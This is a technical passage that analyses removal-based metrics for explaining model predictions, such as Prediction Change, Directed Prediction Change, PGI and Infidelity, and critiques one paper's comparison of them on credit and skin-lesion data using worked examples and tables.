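The terms "deletion" and "insertion" come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Its deletion test removes pixels in MoRF order and computes the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives an example in which a classifier recognizes an albatross and the deletion area is 0.27. This means roughly that 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely fails to recognize the bird. The insertion test starts from an image without the original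 pixels and restores them in the same order, so a higher area is better.

As Gevaert and colleagues point out, inserting the most important features is the same as removing the least important ones, so the MoRF insertion curve is the LeRF deletion curve in reverse. The unweighted ABPC is then the insertion area minus the deletion area. These relationships hold only if both tests use the same baseline and continue until every feature has been replaced. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant color for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, so their two tests evaluate different inputs.

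Using both orders helps detect an error that can't be seen from the MoRF curve alone. Šimić and colleagues show a case in which the predicted probability fell from 1 to 0 after one or two replacements, whichever features they replaced. The MoRF curve looked excellent, but the LeRF curve fell just as fast, because the replacement values had pushed the input far from the training data. The area between the curves is close to zero in such a case. It becomes negative when an attribution systematically reverses the order of importance, which the user can correct by reversing the ranking.

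Hama and colleagues prove that the expected unweighted area for a random ranking is zero, even when features interact. This is because the reverse of a random order is also random, so the two curves are the same on average. The area under the MoRF curve alone has no such reference value, so testers need to run random rankings to interpret it.

The two-curve version is still in use. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) removes whole regions of a medical scan in both orders and reports the unweighted average gap between the two curves. The test removes the same regions in the same way as the explanation method did when computing the attributions. It therefore directly checks the effects that the attributions describe, but it could favor that method over others that define removal differently.

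### Why the result is repeatable, and what it costs

The attribution, the baseline, the step size and the rule for ties determine every altered input, so repeating the test gives the same value. The tester does not need to choose a number of samples or estimate a standard error.

Prediction Change needs a fixed baseline to be repeatable. Samek and colleagues replaced pixels with random colors, so they repeated the removal 10 times for each image. With 100 steps, that makes 1,000 model runs per image for one removal order, as many as Yeh and colleagues used for Infidelity. LIME and SmoothGrad also draw random samples, so recomputing their attributions may change the ranking and therefore the area.

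Determinism alone doesn't make an evaluation trustworthy, although Iselborn and colleagues describe theirs as "deterministic, and hence also trustworthy". A deterministic test has no sampling error, but a poorly chosen baseline distorts the result in the same way every time. An average over a sample of inputs also depends on which inputs are in the sample.

The test takes $2T$ model runs, however many features there are. Each order has $T - 1$ intermediate inputs, and the two orders share the original input and the baseline, so the total is $2(T - 1) + 2 = 2T$. Iselborn and colleagues use 20 steps, so each explanation takes 40 runs. The HELOC credit data has 20 features, so each step removes one. On the skin-lesion images, each step removes about 5% of the image. Removing the 50,176 pixels one at a time in both orders would take about 100,000 runs. The ranking is known in advance, so the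 model can process all the altered inputs in one batch.

Forty runs are one-sixteenth of the 640 that Iselborn and colleagues used for Infidelity on the images. But Infidelity can reuse its runs for other attributions of the same image, so at these settings it needs fewer runs in total once a tester compares more than 16 different rankings. For the 1,536 LIME configurations, Prediction Change could take up to about 61,000 runs per image.

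### Prediction Gap: ranking with random noise

The Prediction Gap on Important features (PGI) also uses the ranking to decide what to change, but it goes back to random noise. The benchmark *OpenXAI* (2022) defines it by adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to the top $k$ features, keeping the others constant and averaging the difference in prediction:

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k = \mathrm{E}_{\varepsilon}\big|\,s(x) - s(x + \varepsilon_{S_k})\,\big|,$$

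where $S_k$ is the set of the top $k$ features and $\varepsilon_{S_k}$ is noise on those features only. A large gap is good. The companion metric PGU adds noise to all the other features instead, and there a small gap is good. As *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) points out, some papers use one fixed $k$ and others average over many sets of important features, so "PGI" can refer to either version.

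Because the noise stays near the input, PGI depends on slopes, not on contributions relative to a baseline. In the linear example with $\sigma = 0.2$, noise on feature 1 alone gives an average gap of 0.48, compared with 0.16 for feature 2 and 0.32 for feature 3. PGI therefore favors rankings by absolute slope.

Estimating the average reintroduces sampling error. For a linear score, the relative standard error with $K$ samples is $0.76/\sqrt{K}$, or 24% with 10 samples. The error for Infidelity is higher, at 45%, because squaring the gaps makes them vary more relative to their mean.

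PGI can also fail if the noise is too small. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a model that uses only the first of two features. PGI ranks the correct explanation above the wrong one only when the noise is wide enough to change the prediction, and inputs altered that much are unlikely to resemble real data. Even with wide noise, PGI was unstable in this example.

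### What the ranking leaves out

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three ways to read an attribution: as a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the most important ones. Infidelity tests the predicted changes, while Prediction Change tests the ranking, so two attributions that rank the features in the same order get the same Prediction Change result. The table compares the unweighted area with the baseline-oriented form of Infidelity, without optimal scaling, when the tester sets one random feature to zero.

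| Attribution | What is wrong with it | Area | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 2, −2) | Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| (−3, 2, 1) | Feature 3 has the wrong sign | 10 | 3 |
| (7, 12, 8) | Every value is 10 too high | 10 | 100 |
| (−30, 20, −20) | Every value is ten times too large | 10 | 459 |
| (−2, 2, −3) | The values of features 1 and 3 are swapped | 8 | 0.67 |

The third attribution presents all three features as evidence for the outcome, although two of them lower the model's score, and it still gets the best possible area. The last attribution is the most accurate of the four wrong ones, but it is the only one that doesn't get the best possible area. A loan applicant who wants to know how much a bankruptcy counted against the application therefore can't rely on an attribution just because it has a good Prediction Change score.

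Ignoring magnitude can also be an advantage. Prediction Change needs no optimal scaling to compare methods such as Guided Backpropagation with others. It also avoids much of the problem that arises when attributions explain logits but the test uses probabilities. In a binary classifier, the probability rises whenever the logit does, so a removal order that lowers the logit as far as possible at every step also lowers the probability as far as possible.

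An attribution's sign affects Prediction Change only through the ranking. If a tester ranked the example's features by absolute value, feature 1 would come first, and removing it raises the score. The area would then be −2 or −10, depending on which of the other two features came next. Prediction Change therefore requires signed attributions if some features count against the outcome. Even a correct signed attribution can do poorly on Prediction Change if its values are slopes, because a slope alone doesn't determine how the score changes on the way to the baseline.

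### When an attribution is optimal

Iselborn and colleagues prove that some attributions get the best possible result. Their theorem concerns the paths from the input $x$ to the baseline $x'$, meaning all the sequences of inputs that arise when a tester removes the features in some order. It assumes that:

- at every input on these paths, the attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n for all $n$, so the attributions of any set of features add up to the drop in score from removing that set
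- the ranking of the features stays the same along every path.

The method's attribution at $x$ is then optimal under Prediction Change.

The proof considers one removal at a time. Sensitivity-1 means that each feature's attribution equals the drop in the prediction from removing that feature alone, so removing the feature with the highest attribution causes the largest drop. The altered input is also on a path, so the same argument applies to the attributions recomputed there. Prediction Change never recomputes them, but if the ranking stays the same, removing features in the original order still causes the largest drop at each step.

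Choosing the largest drop at each step doesn't always give the best curve as a whole, but it does when the ranking of features is the same at every altered input. Suppose feature $i$ always ranks above feature $j$. Removing $i$ then leaves a score at least as low as removing $j$ would, so replacing $j$ with $i$ in any set of removed features can't raise the score. After enough replacements, the set consists of the top $k$ features, so these give the lowest score of any $k$ features. Similarly, the bottom $k$ give the highest. The MoRF curve is therefore as low as possible at every step and the LeRF curve as high as possible, so the area between them is the largest possible with any positive weights.

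For linear models, both assumptions hold for gradient times input with a zero baseline and for Integrated Gradients with the same baseline as the test. Removing a feature has the same effect no matter which other features the tester has removed, so the ranking can't change.

For nonlinear models, Sensitivity-n for all $n$ implies that the score has no interactions between the input and the baseline, so the theorem's other assumption, constant rankings, follows. If the tester assumes only Sensitivity-1, the exchange argument still works, but constant rankings become a demanding condition. With 20 features there are about a million partly removed inputs, and no two remaining features may swap ranks at any of them.

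Some nonlinear models meet this weaker condition. Hama and colleagues show that ordering features by their Shapley values is optimal for any increasing function of an additive model, such as the probability from a logistic regression. If the function is differentiable, Integrated Gradients also gives an optimal order. They also show that the Shapley order need not be optimal for models with general feature interactions.

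Two features that can replace each other are enough to break the condition. Take the score $\max(z_1, z_2) + 0.4z_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a zero baseline. Removing feature 1 or 2 alone changes nothing, and removing feature 3 lowers the score by 0.4, so feature 3 ranks first. But once feature 1 is gone, removing feature 2 lowers the score by 1, so feature 2 now ranks above feature 3.

An attribution of (0, 0, 0.4) correctly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. After each step, its MoRF curve is at 1.0, 1.0 and 0, and its LeRF curve is at 1.4, 0.4 and 0. The unweighted area is −0.2, the worst of any order, but with cubic weights it is +0.22, the best of any order. Under constant rankings, the choice of weights would not affect the optimum.

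Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, state a related condition. One ranking can be best at every step only if the best set of each size contains the best set of the next smaller size. The example fails this condition because the best single feature to remove is feature 3, but the best pair is features 1 and 2. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce rankings with a large insertion area instead of relying on this condition. As with attributions optimized for Infidelity, a good score on the metric that a method optimizes is weak evidence that the method is better in other respects.

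### Removing blocks and breaking ties

Removing features in blocks limits the number of runs but makes the test coarser. Two attributions that put the same features into each block get the same score, regardless of the order within a block. With 20 steps on a 224×224 image, each block contains about 2,500 pixels. Steps this coarse can miss the most important part of the curve. Hama and colleagues mention an image from Petsiuk and colleagues' paper in which hiding about 4% of the pixels changed the classification. With steps of 5%, the first measurement would come after that change.

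Smaller blocks show more detail but require more computation. For time series, Šimić and colleagues recommend regions of 2% to 5% of the input, or 20 to 50 steps. During training, Møller and colleagues instead evaluate the curve at random points. This gives an unbiased estimate of the full area, but with sampling error, whereas the error from evenly spaced steps is fixed.

The shape of the blocks also affects the result. Blocks taken straight from a pixel ranking can be scattered across the image, so a variant called IROF (Iterative Removal of Features) divides the image into connected segments and ranks them by their average attribution. Gevaert and colleagues, who used about 100 segments, explain that the two versions measure different qualities. An attribution that identifies a few decisive pixels may score well under pixel removal and badly under segment removal, while one that identifies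 the right regions may do the opposite.

Tied attributions are common in images. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same attribution, so the ranking doesn't determine which of those pixels to remove first. If a block ends in the middle of a segment, which of the segment's pixels are removed depends on an arbitrary rule. Removing whole segments avoids this. Some ties are harmless. With gradient times input and a zero baseline, every pixel with value zero has an attribution of zero, but replacing these pixels doesn't change the image.

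Breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as pixel position, makes the result repeatable, but it can raise or lower an attribution's score because of an order that isn't in the attribution. Suppose an attribution gives all three features in the linear example the same value. If the tester removes them in the order 1, 2, 3 for MoRF and reverses that order for LeRF, the area is −2. If the software sorts the features separately for MoRF and LeRF and breaks ties by position both times, the two orders are identical and the area is 0. Zero makes more sense for an attribution that doesn't rank the features. Breaking ties at random also gives zero on average, but the result varies from run to run.

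## Why Prediction Change misjudges local attributions, and the directed version

Prediction Change gives a poor score to the gradient of a linear model, even though this gradient exactly predicts the effect of any change to the input. In the running example the gradient is (3, 1, −2), so MoRF removes features 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Step | MoRF removes | Change | Score | LeRF removes | Change | Score | LeRF minus MoRF |
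|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | −3 | – | – | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | Feature 1 | +3 | 0 | Feature 3 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Feature 2 | −2 | −2 | Feature 2 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | Feature 3 | +2 | 0 | Feature 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |

The unweighted area is −2 for the gradient and 10 for gradient times input. The gradient's area is low because of feature 1, which has a value of −1. "Removing" this feature means raising it to 0, which increases the score by 3, as the slope of 3 implies. But the test treats a fall in the score as the correct result of removing the top feature, so the increase counts against the gradient.

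A metric for local attributions should rank the gradient at or near the top here. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) proves that for a differentiable classifier, the gradient is the only attribution whose error in predicting score changes shrinks faster than the changes themselves. For a linear score, the gradient's error is zero at any distance from the input.

Šimić and colleagues advise reversing a ranking when its area is negative, but that doesn't help here. At the mirrored input (1, −2, −1), the gradient is the same but its area is +2. The same correct explanation therefore looks slightly bad at one input and slightly good at the other, while gradient times input gets 10 at both.

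These scores cancel over a whole dataset. For a linear score, the area is the sum of each feature's drop, $g_i(x_i - x'_i)$, weighted by the feature's position in the ranking. The gradient ranks the features in the same order for every input, so only $x_i - x'_i$ varies, and this averages to zero over the dataset if the baseline is the dataset mean. The gradient's average area is then zero, the same as for a random ranking.

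Which attribution method scores best depends on whether the removal raises or lowers each feature. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, study the area under the MoRF curve for linear models. They too find that baseline-oriented methods such as gradient times input are optimal with a zero baseline, but that the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each selected feature.

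The noise moves every feature in the same direction, so its average effect depends only on the slopes. But the direction in the second result should be reversed, because adding positive noise to the feature with the largest positive slope raises the score the most, and a good MoRF curve has to fall. In the example, subtracting the average noise of 0.5 from each removed feature gives the gradient an area of 5, the best possible, while adding it gives −5, the worst possible.

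### The evidence from real models

Iselborn and colleagues found the same pattern on the HELOC credit data and the ISIC skin-lesion images, using one linear model and one neural network for each. The baseline-oriented methods had the highest Prediction Change scores on all four models, and the gradient did only slightly better than random attributions. They standardized the data and used the mean as the baseline, so the cancellation above explains most of this result for the linear models. The cancellation may not be exact, because they measured changes in probability, which is not linear in the features.

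Iselborn and colleagues also tested the effect of the input multiplication directly. Ancona and colleagues showed that many baseline-oriented methods can be written as $(x - x') \odot z$ for some vector $z$. Dropping the factor $x - x'$ leaves $z$, which Iselborn and colleagues call a pseudo-local attribution. They tested pseudo-local versions of Integrated Gradients with four baselines, and of DeepLiftSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, with 12 reference distributions. For both methods, the pseudo-local versions had lower Prediction Change scores than the originals, on the linear models and on the networks.

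For a linear model, the pseudo-local version of Integrated Gradients is the gradient, so that part of the experiment repeats the earlier comparison. For a network, it is the average gradient between the baseline and the input, which can differ from the slope at the input. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the slope at the input 2 is 0, but the pseudo-local attribution is 0.5. The experiments therefore show that Prediction Change rewards multiplication by the input, but not how it treats correct local attributions of a nonlinear model.

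### When Prediction Change gives the wrong verdict

Suppose that raising feature $i$ raises the score, so a positive local attribution is correct and a negative one is wrong. Replacing the feature with its baseline can lower or raise the feature's value. Here $\mathrm{PC}_t$ is the score after the step minus the score before it, and features are ranked by signed attribution. The four combinations of attribution sign and replacement direction are as follows.

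| Attribution | Removal | $\mathrm{PC}_t$ | Place in the MoRF order | How the test treats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, correct | Lowers the feature | Negative | Early | Rewards it, rightly |
| Positive, correct | Raises the feature | Positive | Early | Penalizes it, wrongly |
| Negative, wrong | Lowers the feature | Negative | Late | Penalizes it, rightly |
| Negative, wrong | Raises the feature | Positive | Late | Rewards it, wrongly |

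The test is right when removing a feature lowers its value and wrong when removing it raises its value, regardless of the sign of the attribution or the slope.

Iselborn and colleagues instead state that $\mathrm{PC}_t$ is positive when such a feature decreases, although their own equation makes it negative. This may be partly because they call Prediction Change the "drop" in the score, which has the opposite sign to the equation. But they also list a positive attribution with a decreasing feature as a failure of the test, when the test handles that case correctly. They conclude that Prediction Change works only if the attribution and the perturbation point in the same direction, and they base the new metric on this conclusion.

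### The definition of Directed Prediction Change

Directed Prediction Change (DPC) multiplies each change in the score by two signs:

$$\mathrm{DPC}_t = \mathrm{sgn}(a_i)\;\mathrm{sgn}\big(x^{(t)}_i\big)\;\mathrm{PC}_t,$$

where $i$ is the feature removed at step $t$ and $x^{(t)}_i$ is its value after removal. The tester adds up the DPC values in each removal order to get the two curves, and the rest of the test stays the same. DPC needs no model runs beyond those for Prediction Change.

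Taken literally, the formula would give every attribution a DPC of exactly 0 in the experiments it was written for. Removing a feature sets it to its baseline value, which is zero for standardized data with a mean baseline, and the sign of zero is zero. The published scores are not all zero, so the software must have used another sign.

The text around the formula refers to the direction of the perturbation, which could mean the sign of $x'_i - x_i$, the direction in which the feature moves. It could also mean the sign of $x_i - x'_i$, because the same paper's definition of Infidelity subtracts the altered input from the original. A tester can also rank features for removal by either signed attribution or absolute value. The example gives a different result for each combination of these choices. The last column is the average for random attributions drawn from a Gaussian distribution with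 mean zero.

| Direction sign | Features ranked by | Gradient | Gradient times input | Random, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_i - x'_i$ | Signed value | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| $x_i - x'_i$ | Size | 2 | −10 | 0 |
| $x'_i - x_i$ | Signed value | −2 | −10 | −3 |
| $x'_i - x_i$ | Size | −2 | 10 | 0 |

The first row is for the gradient, whose signs are (+, +, −). The signs of $x_i - x'_i$ are (−, +, +), and the changes in score are (+3, −2, +2). Multiplying the three gives DPC values of (−3, −2, −2). The MoRF curve is then −3, −5, −7 and the LeRF curve is −2, −4, −7, so the area between them is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Cubic weights would make all the areas for the two attributions about 35% smaller, without changing their signs.

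The gradient scores better than gradient times input in only two of the four readings. In the first row, even random attributions score better than the gradient on average.

### Which version the experiments used

The paper by Iselborn and colleagues, posted in November 2025, has no later version or linked code to settle the question. The catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, where they work, lists many variants of the removal test, including the area with decaying weights, but none that uses the direction of the perturbation.

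Evidence in the paper suggests that DPC ranks features by signed attribution rather than absolute value. The proof about Prediction Change removes the feature with the largest attribution value first, which is a signed ranking, and DPC reuses the same removals. The plotted results for the linear HELOC model also fit a signed ranking. If the software had ranked by absolute value and used $x_i - x'_i$, every removal would have counted as a success for the gradient, and the steepest slopes would mostly have produced the largest effects, so the gradient should have scored well above zero. With the opposite sign, it would have scored well below zero and below random attributions. The plotted scores run from roughly −0.0006 to 0, and the gradient has the best of them.

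A signed ranking would make the result depend on which class the tester chose to explain. In a binary classifier with one logit, switching to the other class reverses the sign of every attribution and every score change. The two reversals cancel in each DPC value, but the ranking also reverses, so MoRF and LeRF swap and the area changes sign. In the first row of the table, the scores of 2 and 10 would become −2 and −10, and the gradient would become the preferred attribution. The tester would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the methods when explaining why an applicant is likely to default and why the same applicant is unlikely to repay. Neither Prediction Change nor DPC with a ranking by size depends on the choice of class in this way.

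The cause is that a signed ranking already uses the sign of the attribution, and DPC then uses it again. As the four cases show, a signed ranking needs only one correction, for the direction in which the feature moves:

$$\mathrm{sgn}(x_i - x'_i)\;\mathrm{PC}_t .$$

With this version, the gradient in the example scores 10 and gradient times input scores −2 for both classes. For a linear score, the best order is by $g_i\,|x_i - x'_i|$, so the gradient is guaranteed to be optimal only if all the features are equally far from the baseline. It would still rank a feature with a steep slope too early if that feature is already close to its mean.

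Ranking by size does need both signs, because a feature's rank then doesn't show whether its attribution is positive or negative. The second row of the table is therefore the most sensible reading of the published formula. But the area compares early removals with late ones, so a mistake among the low-ranked features can increase the contrast and improve the score. For example, changing the gradient to (3, −1, −2), which gives feature 2 the wrong sign, raises the area from 2 to 10.

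### How DPC scored the methods

On the linear models, Iselborn and colleagues report that DPC rated the gradient substantially better than the other methods. DeepLiftSHAP, which is optimal under Prediction Change for a linear model if both the method and the metric use the same baseline, often scored below random attributions on HELOC. A metric for local attributions should give these results. But if the ranking used signed attributions, explaining the other class could have produced the opposite order. Repeating the test for both classes would show whether it did.

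The scores overlapped more on the neural networks. Random attributions generally did worse than most methods, which Iselborn and colleagues take as a sign that all the methods capture some local behavior. This comparison is useful because a DPC of zero has no fixed meaning with a signed ranking. As the table shows, the average for random attributions can be above or below zero, depending on the model's slopes.

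DPC also reversed the result of the input-multiplication experiment. The pseudo-local versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLiftSHAP now scored higher than the originals, most clearly on HELOC. This reversal confirms that the added signs remove the preference for input multiplication, but it is weaker evidence that DPC identifies accurate slopes, because the pseudo-local versions describe the whole path to the baseline. For example, with the function that flattens out at 1, removing the feature at the input 2 lowers the output by 1. With the sign of $x - x'$ included, DPC at that step is −1 for the pseudo-local value of 0.5, which counts as a success, and 0 for the true slope of 0.

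The distance to the baseline may matter a lot for the HELOC network. The network was large enough to reach 99.9% accuracy on its training data, but its test accuracy was 73.0%, slightly below the linear model's 73.4%. If it has fitted noise in the training data, its score may rise and fall several times between an applicant's record and the mean. An accurate slope at the record could then have the wrong sign for the full step, and DPC would penalize it. Iselborn and colleagues suggest that future work replace the baseline with smaller, local changes.

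### Why the effect is weaker on images

On the skin-lesion images, each step removes a block of about 2,500 pixels, so there is no single attribution or perturbation to take the sign of. Iselborn and colleagues instead sum the attributions and the perturbations separately over the block and use the signs of the two sums. They found that the pseudo-local attributions gained less from DPC on images than on HELOC and could still rank below their baseline-oriented versions.

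Summing the slopes and the feature differences separately can make DPC count a correct prediction as an error. Suppose one step removes features 1 and 2 of the example together. Their slopes are 3 and 1, and the values of $x_i - x'_i$ are −1 and 2. Both sums are positive, so DPC leaves the change in score as it is. Feature 1 raises the score by 3 and feature 2 lowers it by 2, so the change is +1. DPC counts this rise against the gradient, even though the gradient predicts a rise of exactly 1.

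A tester could avoid this error by multiplying each attribution $a_i$ by $x_i - x'_i$ before adding. The sum $\sum_i a_i(x_i - x'_i)$ over the block is the drop in score that a local attribution predicts. Here the sum is −1, and multiplying the actual change of +1 by the sum's sign gives −1, which counts as a success. For a single-feature block, this is the same as DPC with the sign of $x_i - x'_i$.

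How often the published rule goes wrong depends on the ranking. A signed ranking puts pixels with similar attributions in the same block, so multiplying the two sums usually gives the right sign. A ranking by size can put large positive and large negative attributions in the same block. Their sum may be close to zero, so its sign may depend on a few pixels. The direction sign also loses detail. If a photograph is brighter than average nearly everywhere, almost all its blocks get the same sign, even though some of their pixels are darker than average.

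Iselborn and colleagues suggest two likely causes of the weaker effect. One is the summing, and the other is that images with parts removed look unlike anything in the training data. Using more steps would reduce the first problem but require more model runs, and it would not fix the second.

The problem may also lie in the attributions themselves. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of a feature's effect on Inception V3, a later version of the network that Iselborn and colleagues used for the images. Ancona and colleagues tested baseline-oriented methods, so their finding doesn't apply directly to slopes. But any metric that relies on signs will have trouble distinguishing between methods that all get many signs wrong.

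### What DPC still ignores

Like Prediction Change, DPC uses the size of the attributions only to rank them. The gradient (3, 1, −2) and the vector (300, 0.01, −0.02) get the same score under a signed ranking, although in the second the attribution of feature 1 is 30,000 times that of feature 2. Infidelity would detect this error, with or without optimal scaling.

Removal tests can partly account for magnitude. *FRInGe* uses Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which compares the model's confidence at each step with the share of the total attribution that remains in the image. If the removed pixels held 80% of the attribution but the confidence has hardly changed, the mismatch worsens the score. Multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change the shares, so this test checks the relative sizes of the attributions but not their overall scale.

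## What the direct comparison of the metrics found

Iselborn and colleagues scored the same attributions with both metrics to find out whether DPC can replace Infidelity. They conclude that DPC measures the same property as Infidelity with local perturbations and is almost ten times faster.

The comparison used a linear model and a deep network for each of two datasets, HELOC and ISIC. The HELOC models predict whether a borrower repaid a loan, and the ISIC models distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions.

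| | HELOC credit records | ISIC skin-lesion images |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dataset | 8,290 | 77,227 |
| Test accuracy, linear model | 73.4% | 69.3% |
| Test accuracy, deep network | 73.0% | 88.3% |
| LIME configurations | 729 | 1,536 |
| Other configurations | 46 | 62 |
| Perturbations per input for Infidelity | 1,280 | 640 |
| Removal steps for DPC | 20 in each order | 20 in each order |

The linear image model is less accurate than a rule that calls every lesion benign, which would be right for about 80% of the images. This matters little for the comparison, because an attribution can accurately describe a poor model.

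The seven attribution methods were the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Integrated Gradients, DeepLiftSHAP and LIME. Random attributions and, for images, edge detectors served as references. LIME accounts for 4,530 of the 4,744 combinations of model and configuration. (The settings listed in the paper add up to 4,746, a difference too small to affect anything.)

The comparison uses each configuration's overall score on the validation data, so it applies to choosing a method or setting for general use. Two metrics can rank the configurations the same way by overall score and still rank the explanations of a particular loan denial differently.

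### The rank correlations

Iselborn and colleagues measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares how two metrics rank the configurations. Lower is better for Infidelity and higher is better for DPC, so a negative correlation means the metrics agree. The team analyzed LIME separately because it has many more configurations than the other methods.

The table also converts each correlation into the share of configuration pairs that both metrics would rank in the same order. The conversion assumes the two sets of scores have a roughly Gaussian joint distribution.

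| Model | Correlation without LIME | Same winner | Correlation for LIME alone | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, linear | −0.71 | 76% | −0.83 | 82% |
| HELOC, network | −0.42 | 64% | 0.70 | 25% |
| ISIC, linear | −0.57 | 70% | −0.07 | 52% |
| ISIC, Inception | −0.42 | 64% | −0.64 | 73% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%. Without LIME, Infidelity and DPC agree moderately on all four models. For LIME, they agree well on two models and are almost unrelated on a third. On the fourth, the HELOC network, they mostly disagree, so someone who chose a LIME setting by DPC would tend to choose one that scores poorly on Infidelity.

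The correlations for the linear models are less informative than they look, because many of the configurations produce the same attribution. A linear logit has the same slope everywhere, so SmoothGrad's average equals the gradient. Guided Backpropagation also equals the gradient, because it differs only at ReLU units and these models have none. Integrated Gradients and DeepLiftSHAP equal the gradient too when they omit the multiplication by the input. In total, 23 configurations give the same attribution: the gradient itself, Guided Backpropagation, five settings of SmoothGrad, four of Integrated Gradients and 12 of DeepLiftSHAP.

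On HELOC, these copies are 23 of the 46 configurations. If both metrics ranked all 23 at the top and put the other 23 in unrelated orders, the expected correlation would be between −0.75 and −0.86, depending on how the software handles ties. The reported value is −0.71. For the linear image model, the same calculation gives −0.70 to −0.74, and the reported value is −0.57. The reported correlations could therefore arise even if the metrics agreed only that the gradient is a good local attribution for a linear model. Any metric for local attributions should rank the gradient highly in that case, but this doesn't show that the two metrics agree about anything else.

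This problem is smaller for the networks, because the methods give different attributions there. Iselborn and colleagues report that the correlations are statistically significant. If the 46 HELOC configurations were independent, the correlation of −0.42 would be 2.8 standard errors from zero. But 24 of them are settings of DeepLiftSHAP, which probably get similar scores, so the evidence is weaker than that.

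The correlations also depend on which version of DPC the software computed. With a signed ranking, explaining the opposite class would flip the sign of the DPC area for most methods. Infidelity would stay the same, because the predicted and actual changes would both flip sign, leaving their squared difference unchanged. A correlation of −0.71 could then become about +0.71 for the same model and methods.

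### What a small Pareto set means

For LIME, Iselborn and colleagues also computed the Pareto set of the two metrics, which contains every configuration for which no other is at least as good on both metrics and better on one. For HELOC, the set contains 9 of the 729 configurations for the linear model and 21 for the network. For the images, it contains 11 of the 1,536 configurations for the linear model and 13 for Inception. Iselborn and colleagues take these small sets as a sign that the metrics strongly agree about the best settings.

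Two unrelated metrics would also produce small sets. Sort $n$ configurations from best to worst on the first metric. The configuration in position $k$ belongs to the Pareto set only if it beats all the earlier ones on the second metric. If the metrics are unrelated, each of the first $k$ configurations is equally likely to be the best of them on the second metric, so the probability is $1/k$. The expected size of the set is therefore

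$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n \approx \ln n + 0.58 .$$

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the general result for the expected size of the Pareto set with any number of independent criteria. With two, the expected size grows only as the logarithm of the number of configurations, $n$, whatever scales the criteria use. For a million configurations, it is about 14.

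For unrelated metrics, the formula gives an average set size of 7.2 for 729 configurations and 7.9 for 1,536, with standard deviations of about 2.3 and 2.5. Perfect agreement would give a set of one. All four reported sets are larger than the averages for unrelated metrics, and the set of 21 is almost six standard deviations larger. This benchmark is rough because neighboring LIME settings tend to score alike, but the set sizes provide no evidence that the metrics agree.

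On the linear HELOC model, the metrics have a correlation of −0.83, yet nine configurations remain in the Pareto set. The metrics can give similar rankings overall but different rankings of the top configurations, which are the ones a user would choose between. It would be more useful to know how the configuration with the best DPC ranks on Infidelity, and how the one with the best Infidelity ranks on DPC.

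### The dispute over near-zero attributions

On all four models, some LIME configurations came last on Infidelity but not on DPC, where they scored close to zero and other configurations scored lower. Iselborn and colleagues inspected these outliers and found that a strong penalty in LIME's linear fit had pushed every attribution to almost zero.

They argue that DPC scores these explanations more appropriately. A user can see at once that an explanation with no visible attributions has failed, but may be misled by a wrong explanation that looks plausible. A metric should therefore rank the empty explanation above the misleading one, but Infidelity can rank it below.

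The argument starts from a reasonable view of which error is worse, but its last step contradicts the results. Iselborn and colleagues write that DPC pushes the uninformative configurations toward the bottom of the ranking, yet they report that Infidelity put them there and DPC did not. On the HELOC network, the DPC scores for LIME run from about −0.00025 to 0.00005, so a score of zero is near the top of the range. A tester using DPC to select settings for this network could easily end up with an explanation that contains almost nothing.

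Whether the ranking reveals a fault in Infidelity depends on whether Iselborn and colleagues used optimal scaling, which their paper doesn't mention and Captum leaves off by default. The scores are so small that they almost certainly used it or some other normalization. They drew their random attributions from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. With noise of $\sigma = 0.2$ on even a single input value, such an attribution has an unscaled Infidelity of at least $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Their plot for the skin-lesion images includes random attributions, but its axis ends at 0.0008, 50 times lower. The near-zero attributions also ranked last, which suggests scaling too.

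With scaling, an all-zero attribution always gets the worst possible score, so it ranks last because the tester chose to use scaling. Turning scaling off would give the order that Iselborn and colleagues want, provided the attribution and the test use the same score. In the three-feature example, the all-zero attribution then ranks above the gradient with all its signs reversed, although that reversed gradient gets a perfect score with scaling.

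Iselborn and colleagues say that an L2 penalty caused the outliers, but such a penalty shrinks coefficients without normally making them exactly zero. It is odd that these attributions came last, because scaling enlarges small attributions and should have prevented this if they pointed in the right direction. They may have been so small that the computer rounded their squares to zero, in which case Captum's code treats them as all zeros, or shrinking may have left only numerical noise. Publishing a few of these attributions would show which explanation is right.

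### Can outliers and noise explain the positive correlation?

Iselborn and colleagues suspect that the outliers and the narrow range of the other Infidelity scores explain the correlations of 0.70 on the HELOC network and near zero on the linear image model. They see this as support for DPC.

Sampling noise can't produce a strong positive correlation. If the scores were so close together that noise determined their order, the correlation would move toward zero. Across 729 configurations, two unrelated sets of scores typically have a correlation within about 0.04 of zero.

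The outliers could produce a correlation of 0.70 only if there were too many of them to count as outliers. Suppose a share $p$ of the configurations comes last on Infidelity and first on DPC, and the metrics rank the rest in unrelated orders. The correlation is then $3p(1 - p)$, which reaches 0.70 when $p$ is 37%. The share would have to be even larger if the metrics agreed about the remaining configurations, as they should if they measure the same property. Iselborn and colleagues don't report how many outliers there were.

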